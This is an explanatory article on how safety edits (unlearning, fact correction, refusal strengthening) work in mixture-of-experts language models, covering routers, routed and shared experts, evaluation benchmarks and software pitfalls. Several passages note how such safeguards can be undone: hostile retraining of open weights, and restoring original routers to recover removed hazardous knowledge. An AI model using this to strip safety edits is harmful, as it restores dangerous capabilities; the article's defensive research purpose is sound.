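# Editing the weights of mixture-of-experts models for safety: routers, routed experts and shared experts

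## Mixture-of-experts models and edits to their weights

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network for text in which most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in many small subnetworks called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), a small component called the router picks only a few experts to run. A model with hundreds of billions of weights can therefore run with as little computation as a much smaller one. Routing also makes it harder to make a finished model safer by changing its weights, because a change to one expert acts only on the tokens that reach that expert.

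### The transformer block, with and without experts

Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of several dozen blocks with nearly the same structure. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each block adds its output to it. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the vector holds 2,048 numbers, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026).

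Each block adds to the vector twice. Attention comes first and brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one or more matrices, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a last matrix, the down-projection, to bring the result back to the width of the stream. After the final block the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. (Some recent designs are less simple: DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four parallel residual streams, as *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes.)

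A dense transformer has one feed-forward network per block, and every token goes through all of it. An MoE model replaces this network with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the block adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Many models also include a shared expert, which runs on every token.

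Researchers often study editing on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another Alibaba model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers, each with 128 experts, 8 of which are selected per token, and no shared expert. The model therefore has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, and each token passes through 48 × 8 = 384 of them. Each layer selects its experts separately, from about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8.

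Developers quote two sizes for an MoE model. Total parameters are all the weights in the file, and active parameters are those used to process one token. In a model's name, "30B-A3B" means roughly 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains this convention for an earlier model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives more precise figures for the 30B-A3B model, 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active.

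The number of experts used per token explains the difference between the two numbers. *FORGE* (2026), a study of how to store and run such models efficiently, puts the expert layers of Qwen3-30B at 29 gigabytes in a format that uses one byte per weight, so about 29 billion of the 30.5 billion weights belong to experts. Each of the 6,144 experts therefore has about 4.7 million weights. The 384 experts that a token uses hold 1.8 billion weights, and adding the 1.5 billion outside the experts (attention, embeddings and so on) gives 3.3 billion. Across the five models in *FORGE*, expert layers make up 94 to 98% of model size. Nearly all the weights that someone could edit in an MoE model therefore belong to experts, and each token uses only a small share of those experts.

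Developers do not all count active parameters the same way, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on a model with 31.7 billion weights, gives 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it. In that model, the shared experts hold 1.5% of all expert weights but a quarter of the expert weights that the model uses for any one token.

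### How common the design is

By late 2026 MoE is the usual design for the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, call it the dominant design for frontier language models in general. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes expert layers even in the first few blocks, where its previous generation still had dense networks. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 along with a communication library for MoE models (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on October 15, 2026, has 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. The American start-up Arcee AI built Trinity-Large-Thinking with 256 experts per layer and 4 active (The Decoder, *Arcee AI spent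 half its venture capital*).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141B | 39B | 28% | 8 | 2 | Wong and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 6% | 256 | 8 | Wong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% | 128 | 8 | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
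| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 4% | 128 | 4 | Wong and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32B | 3% | 384 | 8 | Wong and colleagues |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 400B | 13B | 3% | 256 | 4 | The Decoder |

The table also shows a shift from a few large experts to many small ones. One reason, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), is that when a model has only a few large experts, they tend to learn the same common abilities. Smaller experts allow more precisely targeted edits, but there are far more experts to search through.

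MoE is the norm among flagship releases, but that doesn't mean most models in use are MoE. The Qwen Team released six dense models, with up to 32 billion parameters, alongside its two Qwen3 MoE models. The largest models are also a small part of what people download. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of a 2026 report by the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, models above 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those below 1 billion account for 83%.

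### What a weight edit is, and what it is for

A weight edit is a lasting change to the parameters of a trained model. An editor can solve directly for the update that produces a desired output, or can train only a chosen set of parameters further while the rest stay fixed. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a common way to reduce the number of parameters trained. The original matrix W stays frozen, training adjusts only two thin matrices B and A, and the model adds their product BA to W. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, an adapter of rank r has r × (d_in + d_out) trainable parameters, compared with d_in × d_out in the full matrix. At rank 64, an adapter for a 2,048 by 512 matrix has 163,840 trainable parameters instead of about a million.

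Two other kinds of safeguard do not change the weights. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Steering at run time changes the model's computation as it generates text, for example by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* is a study of this kind of steering. In an MoE model, a developer can also steer by adjusting the router's scores as the model processes each token.

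The difference between weight edits and filters or steering matters most for open-weight models. Filters and steering depend on software around the model, which anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out. An edit is part of the weights, so every copy includes it. However, anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which may undo the edit. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists hostile retraining among the threats that a safety edit has to withstand. A company that serves its own model can both edit the weights and filter the traffic.

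Researchers make weight edits to MoE models for three safety purposes.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model is usually called unlearning. *GRIP* (2026), a method for unlearning in MoE models, gives the standard set-up, which divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence the editor wants to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. In practice, editors use samples to represent each set. The forget sample might be papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and the retain sample might be ordinary text. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set and is unchanged on the retain set.

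**Correcting facts.** The editor wants the model to replace an old answer with a new one, for example after a drug's safety warning has changed, without changing neighbouring facts. This edit is much narrower than unlearning and often changes only a single association between a subject and an attribute.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but the training does not work for every phrasing. Some edits aim to make refusal more reliable without making the model refuse harmless requests. Refusal in MoE models is a particular concern because it depends heavily on a small set of experts, according to *SAFEx*, an analysis of which experts matter for safety.

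There is good reason to look for knowledge in the experts in particular. Wong and colleagues trained small MoE models on an artificial phone book, in which each entry pairs a five-letter name with an eight-digit number, and recorded the largest book for which a model could return at least 90% of the numbers exactly. The largest book had 200,000 entries for a model with 32 experts per layer, and 1.2 million for one with 768 experts of the same size and a router that needed less computation, which kept the computation per token about equal. Both models ran four experts on each token, so the additional facts must depend on the larger pool. However, random phone numbers are very different from knowledge of virology, and the experiment does not show which expert holds which fact.

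### Why methods for dense models do not carry over

Researchers developed most editing methods on dense models, where, as Meng and colleagues put it, every feed-forward parameter takes part in every forward pass (one run of the model over its input). The methods rely on this, sometimes implicitly. If an editor changes a matrix W by ΔW, the output for a token that reaches the matrix as a vector a changes by ΔW·a. In a dense model every token reaches the matrix, so the edit applies to every token, and a test on a modest sample of ordinary text uses every edited weight. During training, each batch from the forget set or the retain set also updates all the feed-forward weights, so the retain batches can correct damage from the forget batches.

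When an expert is edited, the change is ΔW·a, scaled by the router's weight for that expert, if the router selects it, and zero otherwise. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive 8 of every 128 tokens, or one in 16, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and one in 64 in Trinity-Large-Thinking. Real routing is uneven, so some experts receive far fewer.

Editing is harder because each token reaches only a few of the routed experts. If the forget set activates an expert often and the retain set rarely does, training can change that expert a great deal because the retain set does little to constrain it. If the forget set never activates an expert, training on that set does not correct it, and a differently worded question could still elicit any hazardous knowledge it holds. A method that estimates from ordinary text how a matrix normally behaves also needs about sixteen times as much text to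 give each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B the coverage that a dense layer would get.

MoE models also have a router, which dense models lack. An edit can change which experts the router selects, either by altering the router itself or by altering its input vectors. The knowledge that the editor meant to remove may then remain in the weights but go unused. *SEUF* (2024), an unlearning method for MoE models, identifies two failures of ordinary unlearning, these shifts in expert selection and excessive damage to experts that had little to do with the target. It confines the edit to the few most relevant experts and keeps the router sending tokens to them.

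In an MoE model, the attention layers and any shared experts still satisfy the dense assumption, because they process every token. An edit confined to these parts applies to every input, but it may change which experts the routers in later layers select.

### How researchers score an edit

An edit has to achieve its purpose and leave the rest of the model intact, so studies report at least two numbers.

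The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and unlearning aims to lower the score to about that level. A score well below 25% is no better, because avoiding the right answers so consistently requires some ability to identify them. Even a score of 25% shows only that the model no longer picks out the right answers in this format. Using another format, or training the model a little further, may bring the knowledge back.

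MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures how much general ability a model loses when it is edited. Like WMDP, it is a four-option test. Its questions cover 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and developers use it as a general measure of ability. The largest Qwen3 base model scores 87.81% in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. WMDP results mean little without MMLU scores, because an edit that ruins a model will also bring its WMDP score down to chance, and only the fall in MMLU will show the damage. MMLU also misses some damage, since a model can keep choosing correct options after its ability to write long, coherent text has suffered.

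MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) suits edits meant to remove particular texts, such as news articles or books, rather than a field of knowledge. Three of its six criteria are whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about their content, and whether an outsider can detect that the texts were in the training data. The other three cover performance on the retained material and how well the method works with larger forget sets and repeated removal requests.

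For refusal, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, so a lower rate is safer. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, whether they disguised them, and who or what judged the replies, so it is safest to compare rates within a study rather than across studies. Meng and colleagues, for instance, report it for six attack scenarios, from plain harmful prompts to tampering with the model itself. Because a model that refuses everything would score zero, this measure also needs to be paired with a test of ordinary usefulness.

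## What the router, routed experts and shared experts contribute to the output

An MoE layer's output is a sum with one term for each expert that runs, so an edit is easy to trace within its own layer. An editor can use the formula for the sum to work out which tokens a change to one component affects and how much it changes the layer's output.

### The layer formula

Let h be a token's residual stream at the start of a block. Attention adds its output a, and the block then rescales the result to a standard size to get a vector u, which the router and the experts all read. The MoE layer computes

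y = Σ_s E_s(u) + Σ_n g_n · W_down,n · k_n(u)

and the stream leaves the block as h + a + y. The first sum runs over the shared experts, and E_s(u) is the output of shared expert s. The second sum runs over the routed experts that the router has selected for this token. For each of them, g_n is the gate weight, W_down,n is the down-projection and k_n(u) is a list of hidden features, the intermediate numbers that the expert computes from u.

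*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting facts in MoE models, uses this formula without the shared experts. Meng and colleagues include the shared experts but simplify the gate weight to 1 for a selected expert and 0 for any other. Their version correctly identifies which tokens an edit reaches, but it can't show how strongly the edit affects them.

| Component | What it reads | What it writes | Tokens that an edit reaches | Strength of the effect |
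|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The streams of this token and earlier ones | A vector, before the router reads the stream | All | Full |
| Router | u | Scores, which become gate weights | All | Depends on the scores; jumps when the selection changes |
| Routed expert | u | A vector | Those for which the router selects the expert | Scaled by the gate weight |
| Shared expert | u | A vector | All | Full, or scaled by the expert's own gate |

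### The router

The router is a single matrix with one row per expert. The score of expert n is the dot product of its row with u, written s_n. The layer keeps the K highest scores (K is 8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B) and converts them into gate weights with a softmax:

g_n = exp(s_n) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where j runs over the selected experts only. The gate weights of the selected experts are therefore positive and sum to 1.

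The router selects experts and weights their outputs, but adds no vector of its own to the residual stream. When the weights sum to 1, the routed part of the output is a weighted average of the selected experts' outputs. Editing the router can change the weights or select different experts, but the layer still only mixes outputs that its experts already produce.

Each row of the router is used to score every token, so changing one row affects the scores of all tokens. If the same experts are still selected, the output changes gradually. For example, if an expert has a gate weight of 0.2, raising its score by 0.1 increases that weight to about 0.216 and shrinks the other gate weights in proportion. If the change moves an expert above the selection cutoff, the output jumps, because that expert is added with its full gate weight and another is dropped. Edits elsewhere in the model can cause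 the same jump by changing u, which is the routing shift described earlier.

Changing only the routers can greatly reduce a model's performance. *SEUF* trained just the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, an older Alibaba model, with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make more errors on the forget set. Accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, which is about chance, and the measure of general ability fell from 59.8% to 29.8%. Training only the experts did similar damage, reducing the two scores to 25.4% and 32.4%. The router-only run left every expert's weights unchanged, so anyone could recover the original model, including its hazardous knowledge, by restoring the original routers. If the unedited version of an open-weight model is already public, this only requires copying a few small matrices.

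### The three matrices of a routed expert

A routed expert has three matrices: a gate projection, an up-projection and a down-projection. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the residual stream has 2,048 numbers and each expert has an internal width of 768, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE*, the documentation for the code that runs the model. The gate projection and the up-projection each turn the 2,048 numbers of u into 768. The expert combines the two results into its hidden features:

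k_n(u) = (W_up,n u) ⊙ σ(W_gate,n u)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and σ is a nonlinear function. The down-projection then turns the 768 features back into 2,048 numbers.

In Qwen3, σ is the SiLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 4 into 3.93 and −4 into −0.07. The gate projection therefore determines whether the up-projection's value gets through for each of the 768 features.

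The router and the gate projection are different components with similar names. The router sits outside the experts and scores them, while a gate projection is inside each expert and acts on that expert's features. In the code for Qwen3.5, the router is called `mlp.gate`, each expert has a `gate_proj`, and the shared expert also has a `shared_expert_gate`. vLLM, a project that develops software for running and compressing models, calls the router "MoE gate projections" in its instructions, which most readers would take to mean the matrices inside the experts. Freezing everything with "gate" in its name would freeze a third of each expert's weights as well as the router. The vLLM instructions avoid this with a pattern that matches only names ending in `mlp.gate`.

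A change to each of the three matrices works differently:

- **Down-projection.** If the matrix changes by ΔW, the expert's output changes by exactly ΔW·k_n(u), and the features stay as they were. An editor can solve for the ΔW that produces a chosen output.
- **Up-projection.** The change passes through the feature gates. A change of 1 in a feature counts as 3.93 if the gate input is 4, and as −0.07 if it is −4.
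- **Gate projection.** The change passes through the nonlinear function, so doubling it doesn't double the effect. There is in general no exact one-step solution for a desired output, and editors normally rely on training.

Computed edits usually target the down-projection for this reason. Gu and colleagues treat each expert as a small memory in which the features are a key that identifies a subject and relation, and the down-projection returns the associated value.

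### How the gate weight scales an edit

Suppose an editor wants to move the layer's output by a vector d on one token by changing a single expert, which has a gate weight of 0.2 on that token. The layer multiplies the expert's output by the gate weight, so the expert's output must move by 5d. If the edit also moves the expert's output by 5d on other tokens, which the editor may never have looked at, the layer's output moves by 2d where the gate weight is 0.4 and by only 0.25d where it is 0.05.

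The other token's features matter too. The smallest change to the down-projection that moves the output by 5d for features k is

ΔW = 5d · kᵀ / |k|²

where kᵀ is k written as a row and |k| is its length. On a token with features k′ and gate weight g′, this change moves the layer by g′ · 5d · (k·k′) / |k|². If k′ is the same as k, the last factor is 1 and the result is the 2d calculated above. If k′ overlaps with k by half as much, a gate weight of 0.4 gives a movement of d. If the two lists of features are at right angles, the edit has no effect even though the router selects the expert. Ordinary text therefore has two layers of protection from an expert edit. Either the router sends the token elsewhere, or the token arrives with different features.

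The editor could also spread the change over all the selected experts. Since their gate weights sum to 1, moving each expert's output by d moves the layer's output by d, without scaling d up. This often makes the total change smaller, measured by squared length. With eight experts at an equal weight of 0.125, changing only one requires moving its output by 8d, which has 64 times the squared length of d. Moving all eight by d gives a total of only 8 times. But this changes eight experts instead of one, and each of them also processes other tokens. Gu and colleagues call this problem inter-expert coupling: the layer dilutes a change to one expert when it combines the outputs, so a method has to decide how to divide the change among the experts.

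All these figures describe the output of the edited layer. The next block normalises the stream before using it, so the same d has less influence on tokens whose stream is already large. Later layers may also amplify or cancel d.

### The shared expert

A shared expert has three matrices, like a routed expert, and reads the same vector u, but it runs on every token without being selected by a router. In the basic formula, its output enters the sum with a coefficient of 1, so changing the layer's output by d requires changing the shared expert's output by d. The same edit affects every other token to the extent that its features overlap with those of the target token. Since the router can't keep the edit away from ordinary text, only differences in features can limit its effect there.

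Meng and colleagues explain that developers introduced shared experts to collect common knowledge that many routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. Although this makes shared experts poorly suited to changing a single fact, it makes them a natural place for behaviour that should apply everywhere, such as refusal, which is the idea behind SEAL.

Shared experts vary a lot in size. The layer counts and widths in the table come from Meng and colleagues. The weight counts follow from three matrices per expert and a stream of 2,048 numbers.

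| Model | MoE layers | Shared experts per layer | Width of each | Weights in shared experts | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 1 | 5,632 | 830M | 5.8% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 27 | 2 | 1,408 | 467M | 2.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 46 | 1 | 1,536 | 434M | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 1 | 512 | 126M | 0.4% |

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an editor who works only on the shared experts has less than half a percent of the model to work with.

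### The attention output

An edit to attention applies to every token at full strength. Editing the key or value matrices also changes the information that later tokens receive from earlier ones.

In each block, attention adds its output to the residual stream before the router selects experts, so an edit to attention can change which experts are selected in that block. Experts run after the selection, so an edit to an expert can't change routing in its own layer for that token and can first affect routing in the next block. An edit to attention therefore changes the stream both directly and through the block's own experts, which makes its total effect harder to calculate than that of an edit to a down-projection.

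### Where the parameters are in Qwen3-30B-A3B

An exact count from the stream width (2,048) and the expert width (768) confirms the earlier estimate from file sizes. Each of an expert's three matrices has 2,048 × 768 = 1,572,864 weights, so each expert has 4,718,592, and all the experts together have about 29.0 billion. Each router has 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 weights, and the 48 routers together have about 12.6 million.

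| Component | Weights in the model | Share | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 28.99B | 95.0% | 1.81B |
| Routers | 0.013B | 0.04% | 0.013B |
| Attention | 0.91B | 3.0% | 0.91B |
| Input and output embeddings | 0.62B | 2.0% | 0.62B |
| Total | 30.53B | 100% | 3.35B |

The attention figure assumes 32 query heads and 4 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide. The embeddings are two matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, each with one row for each of 151,936 tokens. The totals agree with the official figures. The model card reproduced in *Qwen3 30B A3B Base bnb 4bit* also lists 29.9 billion parameters without embeddings, which matches the total here minus the 0.62 billion in the embeddings.

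The down-projections alone hold about 9.7 billion weights, almost a third of the model. A method that edits only down-projections can change more than ten times as many weights as one that edits only attention. The routers are so small that anyone can store a copy of the original weights and compare them with the edited weights in seconds.

Two settings can cause errors when repeating this count. Hugging Face's documentation lists a default of 24 layers for this type of model, but the released Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48. The model also has an `intermediate_size` of 6,144, but this is the width of an ordinary dense feed-forward network. The width of an expert is in `moe_intermediate_size`. Using 6,144 for the experts would give a total of more than 230 billion parameters.

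### Variants of the router

Developers differ in how they turn scores into gate weights. In the version *SEUF* gives, the router applies the softmax to all the experts first, then keeps the K highest values without rescaling them, so the gate weights sum to less than 1. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the layer selects the top two, the softmax over all four gives the selected experts gate weights of 0.61 and 0.22. A softmax over only the selected pair gives 0.73 and 0.27.

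Without rescaling, shifting every selected expert's output by d shifts the layer's output by only 0.83d in the example. The gate weights also depend on all the scores, so raising the score of an expert that remains unselected still reduces the weights of the experts that run. In Hugging Face's code, the `norm_topk_prob` setting controls rescaling. Its documented default is off, but it is on in the released Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same documentation describes the router values that the code can return as both "raw" and "post-softmax", so it is worth checking which they are before computing gate weights from them.

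Some routers replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 does this and then divides each selected expert's value by the sum of the selected experts' values. In the example, the scores of 2 and 1 would become 0.88 and 0.73, and dividing by their sum would give gate weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The sigmoid flattens out near 1, so differences between high scores shrink.

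Routers also need a way to avoid sending most tokens to a few experts. Qwen3's code includes a training penalty for uneven use of the experts. The penalty is not applied when the finished model runs, but editing the model by training it further with the penalty on also pushes it towards even routing, whether or not the edit requires it.

DeepSeek-V3 gives each expert a bias that affects only which experts are selected. The layer ranks experts by score plus bias, then computes the gate weights from the scores alone. During training, an adjustment rule raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that receive too many. Lowering an expert's bias after training would make the router select it for fewer tokens, but would not change the gate weights on any token whose selected experts stay the same. Because the bias is the same for all tokens, lowering it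 would remove the expert first from the tokens for which it was only narrowly selected, whatever their topic. This makes it an imprecise way to remove particular knowledge.

### Gated shared experts, dense layers and models without a shared expert

Some models scale the shared expert's output before adding it to the sum. In Qwen3.5, `shared_expert_gate` computes a number between 0 and 1 for each token and multiplies E_s(u), the shared expert's output, by it. If that number is 0.5, an edit to the shared expert counts for half. The shared expert in such a model still runs on every token, but how much it contributes can vary from token to token. Anyone training the shared expert should therefore measure the gate on harmful requests as well as on ordinary text, since a low value on harmful requests would weaken the edit on the inputs it is meant for.

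In some models, the first few blocks have an ordinary dense feed-forward network. One set of vLLM compression instructions leaves the first three layers uncompressed because they are dense and may be sensitive to heavy compression. An edit to a dense layer, like an edit to a shared expert, affects every token without being scaled by a gate weight, and it can change routing in all the MoE layers that follow. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no dense layers, although Hugging Face's code supports them through a list of layers without experts and a setting for how often MoE layers occur.

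Many recent models have a shared expert. Meng and colleagues list DeepSeek's models from V2 to V4, several GLM models, Kimi K2, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Llama 4 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Mixtral and gpt-oss have only routed experts. Alibaba used a shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2-MoE, dropped it in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and brought it back in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Editing results on Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore don't show how an edit to routed experts interacts with a shared expert. An edit that depends on a shared expert can't be applied to Mixtral, gpt-oss or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

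### How files and software store expert weights

An editor also has to make sure the software changes the intended weights. Many tools select weights by the name or type of the layer that contains them, and for experts, both the name and the type can differ between the model file and the running program.

The published files of Qwen3-30B-A3B store each expert separately. According to *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, documentation for the training framework VeOmni, expert 0 in layer 0 has three entries, one each for `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. The whole model has 18,432 of these matrices. Version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, combines them into 96 three-dimensional blocks of numbers as it loads the files. Each layer has one block for the gate and up-projections of all 128 experts and another for their down-projections, and the name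 `gate_proj` no longer exists. Qwen3.5 files already store the experts in combined form, according to the same documentation.

The change was made for speed. Unsloth, which makes software for training models, explains that programs used to run the experts one after another, while newer routines can process them together. Hugging Face's *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* describes the same mismatch for DeepSeek-V3, whose files list 256 separate experts per layer.

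The combined blocks are no longer linear layers, the standard building block that most tools look for. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for its adapter software, warns that the usual setting for choosing layers, `target_modules`, can't reach such blocks, so the user has to name them in a separate setting, `target_parameters`. A request to adapt "all linear layers" could therefore train attention and leave out 95% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's weights. Training would still run and the loss might still fall, so an editor could report a result for the experts when no expert had changed. The adapter software in VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* avoids this problem by accepting the old names and finding the combined blocks automatically.

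Correctly naming the block selects all its experts at once. Hugging Face's software computes an adapter for every expert in the block, so an editor who wants to change only a few must also keep the others fixed, or write directly to the relevant slices. Rank-64 adapters on all the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 2.5 billion trainable weights. Hugging Face suggests dividing the rank by the number of experts, with a minimum of 1, which reduces the total to about 39 million.

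Adapters and compression tools can fail in another way in older programs that still keep experts as separate linear layers. These tools often wrap a layer so that the program runs the wrapper's calculation instead of the original. Documentation from Harvard's Kempner Institute describes training code that would ignore a wrapper around an expert, because it stacks the experts' weights and multiplies them directly. Its example is low-precision arithmetic, but an adapter that relied on the same kind of wrapper would also have no effect.

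Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, adds further complications. *MoE Expert Quantization*, from the documentation of another training tool, Axolotl, reports that a common quantisation library leaves the combined experts at full size. Quantising them as well reduced the memory needed to train GLM-4.7-Flash from about 127 to 23 gibibytes. vLLM solves the problem by splitting the blocks back into separate linear layers, which most quantisation methods expect. Its software can also send sample text through every expert, including those the router didn't select, so that each one receives data. Someone editing the weights could use the same method to measure rarely used experts, but the measurements would include tokens that those experts never receive in practice.

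Some developers publish experts that are already quantised. The gpt-oss files use a 4-bit format called MXFP4, as Axolotl's *QLoRA with torchao* notes, and Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes a similar 4-bit format for models in the style of DeepSeek-V4. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so small edits can disappear. Suppose the permitted values near a weight are 0.01 apart. When the editor converts the model to a more precise format, each weight stays exactly on a permitted value. If an edit then moves a weight by 0.002 and the editor converts the model back with the same scale, the weight rounds to its original value. An editor can avoid this by publishing the edited experts in the more precise format, though the file will be larger. An editor who publishes a quantised version instead should repeat the safety tests on that version.

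Comparing the original and edited files, expert by expert, catches most of these errors. The weights that differ should be the ones the editor meant to change. If no expert differs, the tool missed them. If a router differs after an edit meant to leave it unchanged, the tool selected too much.

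## How edits change which experts are selected, and how to prevent it

An edit can leave an expert's weights unchanged and still remove its contribution, because the router may stop selecting it. Comparing the expert's weights before and after the edit won't reveal this, so an editor has to run the original and edited models on the same text and compare which experts their routers select.

### Two causes of routing shift

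The router's scores are s = R·u, where R is the router matrix and u is the vector that the router reads. An edit can change both. If R becomes R + ΔR and u becomes u + δu, the scores change by

δs = ΔR·u + R·δu + ΔR·δu

The first term comes from the change in router weights and the second from the change in input. The third is the product of these two changes, so for small edits it is much smaller than the others, and a first-order estimate leaves it out.

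The first term only matters if the editor trains the router. The second is much harder to avoid. An edit to an expert in layer 10 changes the residual stream, so the router in layer 11 scores an altered u. No router weight has changed, so ΔR is zero, and the change in scores is

δs = R·δu

Gu and colleagues use this formula to work out which changes affect a router. Each expert's score changes by the dot product of its router row with δu, so any part of δu perpendicular to all the rows has no effect on the scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router has 128 rows and takes a vector of 2,048 numbers as input, so u can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting the selection in that layer. Such a change may still affect later layers, because the layer's experts take all of u as input and pass the change on through their outputs.

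The formula also gives the effect on the gate weights. For small changes, and with a softmax over all the experts,

δg_n ≈ g_n · (δs_n − Σ_j g_j · δs_j)

An expert therefore gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the changes. This approximation covers gradual changes but not the jump when one expert replaces another. Expert m overtakes expert n when

(r_m − r_n)·δu > s_n − s_m

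where r_m and r_n are their rows of the router matrix. The right-hand side is the gap between their scores before the edit. If the last selected expert is only just ahead of the first unselected one, even a very small δu can change the selection.

### A worked example, and what routing stability measures

Suppose a layer has four experts and its router selects the two with the highest scores. The scores are 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, so the router selects the first and second experts. An edit in an earlier layer changes the scores to 2, 0.95, 1.0 and −1. No score has changed by more than 0.1, but the router now selects the third expert instead of the second.

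The edit leaves the gate weights at 0.73 and 0.27 because the third expert now has the score that the second one had. But the weight of 0.27 now multiplies the third expert's output instead of the second's. If the second expert had kept its place with a score of 0.95, its gate weight would have fallen only from 0.269 to 0.259.

Routing stability for this token is 1/3, because one expert appears in both selections and three appear in at least one. If a layer selects K experts and an edit replaces m of them, the stability is (K − m)/(K + m). With eight selected experts, replacing one gives 0.78, two gives 0.60, three gives 0.45 and four gives 0.33. Two random selections of 8 out of 128 experts would have a stability of about 0.03. Studies report an average over many tokens and layers, so these conversions are only a guide.

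Routing stability counts every replacement equally, whether the lost expert had a gate weight of 0.4 or 0.02. Gu and colleagues point out that small disturbances mostly replace experts with low weights, which contribute little to the output. Routing stability also stays at 1 if the same experts run with very different gate weights. For both reasons, it is useful to report a measure of the gate weights as well.

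Averaging expert use over a whole text before comparing models can hide changes in routing. In *Router Drift Control*, a study of reinforcement learning on MoE models, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare how often each expert runs over a full response. If one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, this measure does not change, although both tokens now use different experts. They also describe how routing can differ between two programs that run the same weights, because their numerical precision and low-level code differ. Unless the original and edited models run on the same software, some of the measured shift may have nothing to do with the edit.

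Changing which experts the router selects appears to do more harm than changing their gate weights. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs eight experts per token, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Keeping the router's selection but discarding its gate weights raised perplexity by 49.7%. Drawing eight experts at random according to the router's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310%, and drawing them with equal probability raised it by 1,667%. These changes are far cruder than a typical edit, but they suggest that an editor who can't preserve both should preserve the selection.

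### How far a shift spreads

Gu and colleagues isolated the effect of changed inputs on expert selection. They made 1,000 factual edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50, and no method changed weights above layer 7. The routers in layers 11 to 40 kept their original weights, so any change in which experts they selected must come from changed inputs.

| Editing method | Stability, layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
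|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| AdaLoRA, a type of low-rank adapter | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| UnKE, an editor designed for dense models | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MoEEdit without its projection | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MoEEdit | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

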